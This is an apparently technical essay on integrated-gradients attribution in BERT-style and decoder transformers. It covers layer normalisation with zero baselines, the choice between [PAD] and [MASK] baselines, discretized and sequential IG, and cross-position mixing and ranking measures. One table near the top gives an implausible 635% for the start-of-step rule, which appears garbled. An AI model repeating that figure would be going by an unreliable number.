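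$$y(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\varepsilon}}, \qquad \frac{dy}{d\alpha} = \frac{\varepsilon}{(\alpha^2+\varepsilon)^{3/2}} .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, the output rises from 0 to 0.999995, reaching half its final value at $\alpha = 0.0018$. A 50-step rule that evaluates the gradient at the end of each step first does so at $\alpha = 0.02$, after 98.8% of the change has occurred.

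| Rule, with 50 points | Share of the true total recovered |
|---|---|
| Start of each step | 635% |
| Middle of each step | 18.4% |
| End of each step | 2.9% |
| Gauss–Legendre | 99.6% |

Gauss–Legendre integration, the rule that Seldon uses, does well because it places its points more densely near the two ends of the path. But BERT's standard configuration sets $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-12}$, and with that value even Gauss–Legendre recovers less than 0.001% in this example.

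*LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on attribution in vision transformers, gives a general version of the result. For any fixed number of evenly spaced points, the approximated zero-baseline IG of layer normalisation tends to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. The paper concludes that IG is not viable on layer normalisation. This is too strong, because the exact integral is still complete and the problem arises only if the path comes close to a vector whose components are all equal. There is no particular reason to expect this on a line from the [PAD] embedding to a word's embedding.

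The fault shows up as a completeness gap. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, the end-of-step rule explains 3% of the output with 50 steps, 49% with 300 and 84% with 1,000. This gap closes slowly as steps are added and depends heavily on the integration rule, whereas more steps do not close the gap left by a partial attribution target.

Closing the gap doesn't make the scores sensible, however. Suppose two positions hold the vectors $(6, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$, and the explained output is the product of their first normalised coordinates. Both vectors normalise to almost exactly $(1, -1)$, so the rest of the network receives almost the same input from each. IG on the normalised embeddings gives each position 1/2. Exact IG on the unnormalised vectors gives 1/3 to $(6, 2)$ and 2/3 to $(3, 1)$. The larger vector gets less credit because it reaches its normalised value sooner, when the other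 factor is still small. In general, a vector with $r$ times the standard deviation of the other gets $1/(1+r)$ of the product. With a zero baseline, the token ranking can therefore depend on a difference in size that normalisation removes.

### Which targets are exposed

In BERT, using a zero baseline for the summed embeddings produces the full effect because their variance falls to zero. Using one for the word embeddings alone avoids the full effect if the position and segment vectors stay in place and keep the variance above zero. However, a zero word vector then hardly represents an absence of input, since layer normalisation scales the remaining position and segment information to the length of any other embedding.

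The normalised embeddings and the hidden states of layers 1 to 11 are an intermediate case. The next normalisation acts on the hidden state plus the attention output, which contains constant bias terms that do not shrink with the hidden state. These bias terms keep the variance from reaching zero along the path, but if they are small, much of the change can still come early in the path. There is no further normalisation between layer 12 and the head.

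GPT-2 and most later language models instead normalise the input to each attention or MLP block and leave the residual vectors unnormalised. A zero baseline is a problem at every layer of these models, because the hidden states go straight into a normalisation. The effect is partial in the lower layers, where the residual connection also carries the unnormalised vector upwards, and complete after the last block, where only a final normalisation separates the hidden state from a linear head.

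The residual connection may do less than one would hope to keep a transformer sensitive to the scale of its input. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) trained transformers on a 3D task using inputs at varying scales. A model made only of attention over normalised inputs easily became insensitive to scale, and its only remaining error came from the bias in the input projection. In a full transformer, the residual stream is another source of error. The trained model compensated by producing attention outputs much larger than the residual vectors, so rescaling the input had less effect. Unlike these models, a text classifier may have no reason to learn this.

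Attributing to the embeddings after normalisation solves the problem only in BERT, where the first residual connection starts after the normalisation, so all the input information passes through the normalised embeddings. In a model that normalises before each block, the residual connection carries the unnormalised embeddings around the normalisation, so attributing to the normalised copy captures only part of the input's effect.

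### Changing the gradient instead

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, analysed the same collapse for a simpler method, gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient at the actual values by those values. They asked whether the scores below a layer normalisation add up to the scores above it, a property they call conservation. For gradient × input the answer is

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)} \sum_i R(y_i) ,$$

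where $R(x_i)$ and $R(y_i)$ are the scores of the components before and after normalisation. For $x = (3, 1)$ with $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, only one part in 100,000 gets through. IG with a zero baseline meets the same factor at every point, with $\alpha^2\mathrm{Var}(x)$ in place of $\mathrm{Var}(x)$, and it recovers the total only from the tiny stretch where $\alpha^2\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is not much larger than $\varepsilon$.

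Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the denominator of layer normalisation as a constant when computing the gradient. They do the same with attention weights, which also break conservation. To test the resulting scores, they started with a text made entirely of "unknown" tokens and restored the original tokens from the highest score down, measuring the average probability of the correct class along the way. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the average probability was 0.847 for gradient × input. Holding the attention weights constant raised it to 0.855, holding the denominator constant raised it to 0.907, and doing both raised it to 0.908, so most of the problem on this dataset evidently came from the normalisation.

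This repair fails if applied unchanged to IG. For $x = (3, 1)$ with the denominator held constant at each interpolated point, the integral becomes $\int_0^1 d\alpha/\sqrt{\alpha^2+\varepsilon}$, which is about 6.45 instead of 1. Gradient × input with a constant denominator gives the correct total because it uses only the denominator at the actual input.

### Zero, [PAD] or [MASK]

Token ids can't be interpolated, so a token baseline such as [PAD] is defined at one layer and the path is drawn at another. TruLens' *Attribution Parameterization*, the documentation of another attribution library, describes separate settings for the layer where the baseline is defined, the layer where interpolation happens and the layer that receives the scores. A description such as "IG with a [PAD] baseline" leaves the last two unspecified.

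One test of a baseline is whether it removes the signal that IG is supposed to explain. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) ran this test on a model that reads a search query and a document together and judges whether the document is relevant. It measured the difference between the "relevant" and "non-relevant" outputs, averaged over 1,000 examples and scaled to 1 for the original texts. Replacing all tokens with [PAD] lowered the difference to 0.21, but replacing them with zero vectors lowered it only to 0.67. IG with the zero-vector baseline would therefore have attributed only about a third of the signal. Replacing just the query, with either [PAD] tokens or zero vectors, left the difference at 1.

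A baseline that gives a neutral output may still be unsuitable, because the model may never have learned to interpret it. BERT normally hides padding from attention, but Captum's and Seldon's examples keep the actual text's attention mask while interpolating, so the model attends to [PAD] vectors as though they were words. Enguehard (2023) adds in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that the [PAD] embedding is untrained and might lie close to some words and far from others by accident. He prefers [MASK], which pre-training taught the model to treat as a stand-in for any word. A text made entirely of [MASK] tokens is still unfamiliar to BERT, however, because pre-training masked only a small share of each text and fine-tuning a classifier on ordinary reviews involves no [MASK] tokens.

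*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists these three baselines for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and adds the mean of all input embeddings as a fourth. It keeps [CLS], [SEP] and [PAD] unchanged in every baseline, which fixes their scores at zero. Seldon's example does the same for all special tokens, including [UNK], which stands for words outside the vocabulary. An unknown word therefore scores zero whatever its effect on the classification.

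### Discretized IG

Even when the endpoints are well chosen, the points on the straight line between them are not embeddings of any word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the line with a path that stays close to real words. Starting from a word in the text, the method picks one of the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary as the next point. It adjusts any component of that neighbour that would move away from the baseline, so that every component changes in only one direction, and then repeats the search from the chosen neighbour.

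Sanyal and Ren tested the method on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), each fine-tuned on three sets of film reviews, with [PAD] as the baseline. They masked the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured the average change in the log-probability of the predicted class. A more negative value means that the masked words mattered more to the prediction. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the value was −0.95 for ordinary IG and −1.26 for the better of two versions of discretized IG. They reported an advantage for discretized IG in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

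Their own controls weaken the explanation that the improvement comes from using nearby words. When they chose the intermediate words at random from the whole vocabulary, the value for DistilBERT on IMDB reviews was −0.83, compared with −0.45 for ordinary IG and −0.88 for the best discretized version. Random words gave about nine tenths of the improvement on that dataset and about two thirds on Rotten Tomatoes reviews.

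The new path also makes the usual check on accuracy harder. Going from 10 to 300 points reduced ordinary IG's completeness error from 8.1% to 0.7%, but raised discretized IG's from 2.3% to 11.0%. Extra points take the path through more words, so they lengthen it instead of refining it. Inserting midpoints between the existing points does refine it, and three rounds of this reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9%. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) instead places evenly spaced points on the straight line, then looks for a word near each.

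Enguehard repeated the comparison with both baselines. These are his results for BERT on the same measure:

| Method | SST-2, [PAD] | SST-2, [MASK] | IMDB, [PAD] | IMDB, [MASK] | Rotten Tomatoes, [PAD] | Rotten Tomatoes, [MASK] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.66 | −0.98 | −0.58 | −1.58 | −0.80 | −1.19 |
| Discretized IG | −0.88 | −0.78 | −0.97 | −1.06 | −1.06 | −1.05 |
| Sequential IG | −1.30 | −1.19 | −1.96 | −2.12 | −1.55 | −1.52 |

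The choice of baseline was evidently a bigger problem than the straight-line path. Discretized IG beat ordinary IG in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset when the baseline was [PAD], but ordinary IG won all nine when it was [MASK]. On IMDB, switching from [PAD] to [MASK] changed BERT's result from −0.58 to −1.58. This means that masking the top-ranked words left the predicted class with about 56% of its original probability when the ranking used [PAD] as the baseline, and about 21% when it used [MASK].

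### Sequential IG

Enguehard's own method, Sequential IG, also changes the path. It moves one word at a time from [MASK] to its actual embedding and keeps all the others at their actual values. Ordinary IG moves all words away from the baseline together, and he argues that the intermediate sentences can have a very different meaning from the original. With [MASK] as the baseline, Sequential IG beat ordinary IG in eight of the nine combinations.

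For each word, completeness gives

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = F(x) - F(\text{the text with word } i \text{ masked}) .$$

The score of a word is therefore the change in output when that word alone is masked. The method then divides all scores by a common norm, which leaves their order unchanged. As with the score of a single neuron, this change can be computed from two runs of the model, without an integral. Enguehard reports that sequential IG took about five days for 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT on one graphics card. Masking each word in turn would give the same token ranking, apart from numerical error in the integral, and would take one run per word plus one on the full text. Scores defined by masking should also be expected to do well in a test that masks the highest-scoring words.

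Because each word has its own baseline, the scores do not sum to the change in output from a fully masked text. The "not good" network from the discussion of hidden layers outputs −1 for the phrase and 0 if either word is missing. Sequential IG gives each word the full −1 that they produce jointly, so the scores sum to −2. On SST-2 sentences with BERT, Enguehard measured an average discrepancy of 4.82, compared with 0.30 for ordinary IG. Sequential IG is therefore better suited to measuring one word's effect in its context than to dividing a decision among the words.

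### A model trained on masked text

The doubts about [MASK] are smaller for a model trained on text with widely varying amounts of masking. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. Its training masked a random share of the tokens in each block of text, from none to all. The [MASK] embedding therefore became a learned representation of missing information at a position, and Madsen and colleagues use it as the baseline for IG on the token embeddings. They argue that models trained only to predict the next token have no such baseline, because they never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as missing input.

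They go further and describe the whole path as made of states the model was trained on. That is true of the endpoints, but neither Steerling-8B nor BERT was trained on an embedding halfway between [MASK] and "superb". The training makes it meaningful to compare a token's presence with its absence, but it doesn't guarantee that every gradient in between is reliable.

Steerling-8B generates text rather than classifying it, and the explained output is the logit of a generated token. However, Madsen and colleagues note that earlier work had already introduced masked inputs during fine-tuning, and anyone training a text classifier can do the same. They also define the quantity to measure as the change in the logit when one token is replaced by [MASK]. IG gives exactly that change if only one token moves along the path, as in sequential IG. If all tokens move together, IG instead divides their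 joint effect on the logit among them, even if the model was trained on inputs like the baseline.

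## Does a hidden state still stand for the word at its position?

Attention mixes information across positions, so a score at position $i$ of layer $l$ applies to everything the network has stored there, some or all of which may come from other words.

If the baseline keeps [CLS] unchanged, its input IG score is zero. But [CLS] attends to different words in the text and in the baseline, so its hidden state after layer 1 differs between the two, and layer IG can give it a large score that comes entirely from other positions. An ordinary word's hidden state changes partly because the word itself replaced a baseline token and partly because its neighbours did, and the score at its position includes both effects.

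### What attention adds and the residual connection keeps

If $x_i$ is the vector that enters a BERT layer at position $i$, the attention step turns it into

$$\tilde x_i = \mathrm{LN}\Bigl(x_i + \sum_j \sum_h \alpha^{h}_{ij}\, f^{h}(x_j)\Bigr) .$$

Here $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ in head $h$, and $f^h$ is the affine map that the head applies to each vector before averaging. Terms with $j \neq i$ come from other positions. The residual connection adds $x_i$ unscaled. Layer normalisation divides the sum by one number, so the output is still a sum of one part per position, plus a constant.

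Kobayashi and colleagues used this split in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* to measure how much each attention step mixes in from other positions. They added up the parts from all other positions and divided the length of the resulting vector by that length plus the length of the position's own part. On 992 Wikipedia passages, this mixing ratio averaged 18.8% in the smaller BERT model and 16.2% in RoBERTa. Computed from attention weights alone, the averages would have been 97.1% and 95.8%. The difference arises mainly because the attention output is much shorter than the residual vector it is added to.

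The average covers a wide range, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT. Earlier layers mix more than later ones, and models with fewer layers mix more per layer (37% in BERT-tiny, 15% in BERT-large). The measurement leaves out the MLP, which can transform a position's own information together with information from other positions. Also, the part that an attention step preserves comes from its input vector, which is already a mixture from layer 2 onwards.

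### Which positions the classification head can reach

At the top of the network, the wiring alone determines much of the token ranking. BERT's head reads only the final [CLS] vector $h_{\mathrm{CLS}}$, so the explained output is a function $G(h_1,\dots,h_n) = g(h_{\mathrm{CLS}})$, and for every other position

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_i} = 0$$

at every point of the hidden space. The integrand is zero along any path, so layer IG, conductance and internal influence all give these positions exactly zero, whatever the baseline. It makes no difference whether the explained output is a logit or a probability, or whether a tanh layer comes before the head. The other final states can still hold information: *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a review of fast classifiers, cites work by Behrendt and colleagues in which other tokens held useful information that the [CLS] vector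 had discarded.

With mean pooling and a linear head, the logit is

$$G = b + \frac1n \sum_i w\cdot h_i , \qquad\text{so}\qquad S_i = \frac1n\, w\cdot(h_i - h'_i) ,$$

where $S_i$ is the token score at position $i$. Each position's gradient is the constant $w/n$, so layer IG and conductance agree and no integral is needed. Every position scores its own linear contribution to the logit. That contribution can still contain other words, because twelve rounds of attention have already shaped $h_i$.

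One layer below the [CLS] head, the other positions regain a limited influence. In layer 12, [CLS] compares its query vector $q$ with a key vector $k_j$ at each position, turns the results into attention weights $\alpha_j$, and collects the weighted sum $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$ of the positions' value vectors. Other positions can affect the output only through their keys and values. For a single head with $s_j = q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of these vectors, and $u = \partial G/\partial o$, the gradients are

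$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial v_j} = \alpha_j\, u , \qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j\, u\cdot(v_j - o) .$$

Both contain the factor $\alpha_j$. A position that receives no attention from [CLS] in any head, at any point on the integration path, scores zero at layer 11, however much information it holds. If the attention weights stay constant, the score is $\alpha_j\,u\cdot(v_j-v'_j)$. Suppose lower layers have copied the sentiment of "superb" into the position of "but", so that both positions have the same change in value, and [CLS] attends to "but" with weight 0.5 and to "superb" with weight 0.25. Then "but" scores twice as high as "superb", even though the information came from "superb".

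At layer 10 the restriction is gone, since a position can reach [CLS] through any other position.

The key matters for special tokens such as [SEP] and [CLS]. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that BERT's deeper layers place much of their attention on these tokens regardless of relevance, and describes them as a place for surplus attention. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that language models do this to limit mixing between tokens. If the value vector of [SEP] were near zero, attending to it would add little to the output, and the value route would give it almost no score. But the second gradient would then be approximately $-\alpha_j\,u\cdot o$, which need not be small. Raising the key's match with the query takes attention away from the other positions, so [SEP] can get a score for how much attention it absorbs, provided its key differs between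 text and baseline.

### Recovering the word

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested whether a hidden state still identifies its own token. They ran 408 sentence pairs (21,723 tokens) through the smaller BERT model without fine-tuning. For each layer, they trained a linear map from hidden states back to input embeddings and applied it to unseen sentences. They then checked whether the nearest input embedding in the same text belonged to the original token. At the last layer, it did for 93% of tokens.

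That figure is impressive for a vector that has been through twelve layers, although the lookup had only 58 candidates on average instead of BERT's whole vocabulary. The map also has to suit the layer, since one trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. Without a map, hidden states stayed close to their input embeddings up to about layer 4 and then drifted away steadily.

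The same kind of map could also recover neighbouring tokens, but much less often, and its success fell further with distance and depth. A hidden state therefore contains its own word in an especially accessible form, along with traces of others. Pre-training encourages this because BERT has to predict the original token at each position chosen for the masking task, and some of those tokens remain visible. Fine-tuning a classifier drops that task. In BERT models fine-tuned on two classification tasks, Brunner and colleagues found that matching hidden states at layers 11 and 12 by distance was markedly harder than before fine-tuning. Matching them by angle changed little, so fine-tuning does not seem to erase the word's identity.

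However, being able to recover a word from a hidden state is weak evidence that the network uses it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different inputs to a transformer language model lead to different hidden representations, and they found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. Their algorithm reconstructs the exact text from hidden activations. If everything about the input is recoverable in principle, finding one word in a hidden state can't show that the network relies on it. The proof covers decoders, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the question remains open for encoders such as BERT.

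A hidden state can also stand for more than its own token. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) gave language models text split into single characters and compared the hidden states with the embeddings of whole words. In all the models, a substantial fraction of the words could be recovered from the states at character positions. Likewise, an attribution score at "##power" may belong to the whole word "empower".

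### How much of a state comes from its word

To measure mixing over all layers up to a given one, Brunner and colleagues introduced *hidden token attribution*. It takes the gradient of a hidden state $e_j$ at position $j$ with respect to each input embedding $x_i$ and compares the sizes:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j/\partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j/\partial x_k \rVert} .$$

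The share $c_{jj}$ is the word's contribution to the hidden state at its own position. The table lists its median next to a rough estimate based on the mixing ratio of Kobayashi and colleagues, which assumes that each layer replaces 18.8% of the vector with information from other positions.

| After layer | Own share, hidden token attribution | States with another token as main contributor | Own share if each layer replaces 18.8% |
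|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% | 81% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% | 29% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% | 8% |

The two approaches disagree badly after one layer but end up close together. Much of the early gap may come from how they combine the effects of the other tokens. Hidden token attribution adds the lengths of these effects, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors before taking the length, so effects in different directions partly cancel. Suppose a word's own effect has length 1 and each of 57 other tokens has an effect of length 0.04 in a random direction. Adding the lengths gives the word a share of 30%. Adding the vectors gives the other tokens a combined length of about 0.30, so their share, the mixing ratio, is only 23% for the same state.

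The gradient also includes the MLP, which the mixing ratio omits. Kobayashi and colleagues object that the gradient ignores the size of the input vector. The replacement calculation is crude as well, because some of the information a position takes in from its neighbours in later layers may have originally come from that position.

In Brunner and colleagues' results, the linear map failed to identify 7% of tokens at the last layer, and 30% of states there had another token as their main contributor. The map therefore identified at least 23% of tokens from states to which another token had contributed more.

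Most of the information a hidden state takes from other tokens is local. The nearest neighbours contribute most at every depth, although distant tokens contribute more in the upper layers than in the lower ones. If the same holds for a classifier, a score at "but" in "slow but superb" is more likely to reflect the words on either side than words from the far end of a long review. The exception is [CLS], which in the pre-trained model drew most heavily on the tokens around the [SEP] between the two sentences, probably because pre-training used [CLS] to judge whether one sentence followed the other.

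### Sentiment stored at commas and periods

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) traced how sentiment moves between positions. They found a direction in the hidden space of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of decoder models, along which positive and negative words lie at opposite ends. In 27 examples with negation, they compared the value along this direction at the negated word after layers 1 and 10 of the smallest GPT-2. The sign flipped in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on how they had found the direction. At "doubt" in "don't doubt it", for example, the state changed from negative to positive. The mechanism in the "not good" example therefore occurs in a trained model, where the position of "doubt" comes to hold the sentiment of the phrase.

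Sentiment also moves to tokens that have none of their own, such as commas. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, followed by the start of a sentence about how one of them feels. They replaced internal vectors with those from a story with the preferences reversed, keeping the attention weights fixed. Replacing the vectors for the phrases stating the preferences, including their commas, reduced the difference between the logits for "excited" and "nervous" by 75%. Replacing only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the commas reduced it by 37%, about half the full effect.

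The model relied more on punctuation when irrelevant text followed the phrases. With no extra text after the phrases, replacing the periods had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens after the phrases, the ratio was 1.15.

The effect was smaller on real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank that had at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. They conclude that nearly half of the sentiment-related accuracy passes through commas. But the logit difference, which is closer to what IG divides, fell by 71% when the direction was removed everywhere and by 18% when it was removed only at commas, so the commas' share by this measure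 is about a quarter.

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether one direction can fully capture sentiment. The result for commas doesn't depend much on the answer, because Tigges and colleagues replaced the entire vector at each comma with an average comma vector. Accuracy fell by 19 points and the logit difference by 17%.

Hidden states at punctuation hold more than sentiment. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models to reconstruct the preceding text from the hidden states at a single position. Across the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from determiners and punctuation and worst from nouns. This shows what the states contain, but not whether the models use that information. Their evidence that the models do use it is less convincing. Deleting punctuation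 from multiple-choice questions lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy only from 43.0% to 41.9%. Deleting common function words lowered it to 36.5%, but that also damages the questions.

Classifiers differ in how much they depend on such storage. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models to judge whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. One layer at a time, they set to zero either the hidden states at periods and question marks or all the others. In GPT-2, the punctuation states were both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in five of twelve layers. The same was true of one of 24 layers in DeepSeek and none in Gemma.

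Part of the GPT-2 result may reflect which position the classifier uses. The example prompts end in a question mark, and a GPT-2 classifier normally uses the last token, so in the upper layers the question mark would be important for the same reason as [CLS] in BERT. The periods, however, were necessary in layers 0 to 4. Exchanging the state at the first period had the most effect at layer 4, which is also where exchanging the first sentence stopped having much effect. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the sentence's information moves to its period in those layers. A layer score at a period could then be large even though the period itself gave the model almost no information.

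### Background patches in images

In vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and process them as tokens, a position can lose much of its original content. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, examined DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images. About 2% of its patches had output vectors with unusually large norms. These patches were mostly in uniform background areas, where a patch adds little information beyond what its neighbours contain, and their norms began to stand out around layer 15 of 40.

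Linear models trained on single patches showed what these vectors contained:

| Task | Normal patches | High-norm patches |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Model of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |

The hidden state for a patch of empty sky could therefore identify an aircraft far better than an ordinary patch's state, while holding less information about the sky. The advantage on ImageNet was small. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large models reuse redundant patches to store global information. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) qualifies this conclusion, finding that high-norm patches relate more to structure and texture than to high-level concepts.

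When Darcet and colleagues trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, the long patch vectors disappeared. This makes heat maps smoother, but it doesn't necessarily make layer scores easier to assign to parts of the image. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that the [CLS] vector can then draw on registers as well as patches. A score at a register doesn't correspond to any part of the image, just as a score at [CLS] doesn't correspond to any word in a review.

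The parallel with text is limited. Tigges and colleagues found evidence that the hidden states at commas store information, but they did not show that those states no longer identified the comma. BERT's high recovery rate suggests that text encoders mostly add to a word's state without overwriting it.

### A recognisable word with borrowed content

Recovery rates and mixing ratios are computed from the whole hidden state, but a classifier may use only a small part of it. Suppose a mean-pooled classifier reads "slow but superb", and the final state at "but" differs from its baseline state by the vector $(10, 1)$. The 10 marks the word "but", and the 1 came from "superb" through attention. A probe would easily recognise "but", and measured by length, only 1/11 of the change, or 9%, came from another word. If the head's weights are $(0, 3)$ and there are five positions, the score at "but" is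 $3 \times 1/5 = 0.6$, all of it from "superb".

High identifiability and low mixing therefore don't guarantee that a layer score belongs to the visible word. Checking this requires a measure that includes the effect on the explained output. One such measure is the grid of flows behind conductance, which attributed most of the score at "good" to "not".

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, measured this kind of effect in a recent text classifier. Laya is based on ModernBERT, a newer encoder with 28 layers, and reads a question, a text and several answer options. Each option has a name and a description, with a [MASK] token in front as a marker, and the network produces one score at each marker. Khan and colleagues moved the names to the wrong descriptions, which often misled a version that they had fine-tuned. They then copied hidden states from the run with correct names into the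 run with swapped names, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the correct option's lead returned. With layers numbered from 0, the results on two of the four question types were:

| States copied | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name tokens | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

At layer 12, the decision depended on the names through the states at their own positions. By layer 24, those states no longer mattered for the choice between the two runs, because the information had already moved to the markers. The architecture forces such a result in the [CLS] proof, but not here, because two more transformer layers above the encoder can still mix all positions. The other two question types showed the same shift a little later. All the texts were synthetic. The figures are not layer IG scores,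 because they compare two arrangements of names instead of a text and an empty baseline.

Khan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the marker states and could decode the option's name from layer 0 onwards. Yet copying the correct marker states had almost no effect on the decision before layer 13, because later layers moved information from the swapped names into the marker states again.

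## How much do token rankings change from layer to layer?

Attention mixes information across token positions, so layer IG may rank the tokens differently from input IG. To test how much the rankings differ in practice, we need a measure of agreement and an estimate of how much a ranking varies when the layer stays the same.

### Comparing two rankings

The usual measure is Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of tokens and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

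$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

Suppose the two methods gave these invented scores for "slow but superb":

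| Token | Input IG | Layer IG at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| but | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| slow | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| [SEP] | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| [CLS] | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Five tokens make ten pairs, four of which change order: [CLS] overtakes "but", "slow" and [SEP], and [SEP] overtakes "slow". Tau is therefore (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. Without [CLS], only one of six pairs changes order, and tau is 0.67. Tau can thus depend more on whether special tokens are included than on changes in the ranking of the words.

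A tau of 0.2 on five tokens is also weak evidence, because tau between random orderings of five tokens has a standard deviation of 0.41, compared with 0.07 for 100 tokens. Results on short sentences therefore need averaging over many texts.

Top-$k$ overlap ignores the order of tokens below the top $k$. Here the two rankings share one of their top two tokens and two of their top three. Two random sets of three tokens drawn from the same five would share 1.8 on average, so overlap means little when $k$ is close to the number of tokens in the text.

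Tau counts a swap between two negligible tokens as much as a swap at the top, which is a problem for long texts. Suppose "superb" scores 2 in both rankings, and the other four tokens score 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 in one ranking and the reverse in the other. Tau is −0.2, but Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is above 0.999. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) argue in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* that Pearson's correlation is better suited than rank correlation to comparing attribution methods. However, a single large score, perhaps at [SEP], can raise Pearson's correlation enough to hide disagreement about all the words.

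At the top layer of a [CLS] classifier, tau is almost uninformative because every position except [CLS] has an attribution of zero. In a five-token input, only the four pairs that include [CLS] are ordered. Tau is therefore −0.4 if input IG ranks [CLS] last and +0.4 if it ranks [CLS] first, regardless of the words' scores.

### Sum or length

Two studies can also rank tokens differently at the same layer if they use different rules to combine each vector's component scores into one token score. Suppose the component scores are (3, −3) at one position and (1, 1) at another. The sums are 0 and 2, but the Euclidean norms are 4.24 and 1.41, so the two rules rank the positions in opposite orders.

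Summing a position's component scores is usually better than taking their norm for explaining a decision. For example, if a linear output has weights (1, 1) and two positions' vectors move by (3, −3) and (1, 1), their component scores are also (3, −3) and (1, 1). The first movement leaves the output unchanged, but the norm ranks that position first. The norm also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the component scores to (0, 0) and (2, 0) for the same network and movements. The sums are still 0 and 2, but the norms are now also 0 and 2, so the second position ranks first.

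The norm also discards the sign, so a word that strongly lowers the predicted class's score ranks near the top by norm but at the bottom by signed sum. When the tokenizer splits a word, its rank also depends on whether the pieces' scores are added or averaged. If "em" scores 0.2 and "##power" 0.1, "empower" gets 0.3 by adding and 0.15 by averaging, which is enough to move it past other words.

### The closest measurement: BERT answering questions

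Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, come closest to measuring how layer IG changes with depth. They fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD and DuoRC, two datasets that require finding the answer to a question in a passage. At each of the twelve layers, they used layer IG, with a zero baseline and 50 steps, to attribute the probability of the predicted answer's start and end to the passage words.

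For each layer, they took the norm of every word's component scores and rescaled the results to sum to 1, which makes them a probability distribution $P$ over the words. To compare two layers, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q) ,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no word in common. They averaged it over 1,000 examples from each dataset, once with only each layer's top two words and once with those two words removed.

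| Words compared | SQuAD, lowest to highest layer pair | DuoRC, lowest to highest layer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Top two only | 0.08 to 0.72 | 0.23 to 0.89 |
| All except the top two | 0.09 to 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.28 |

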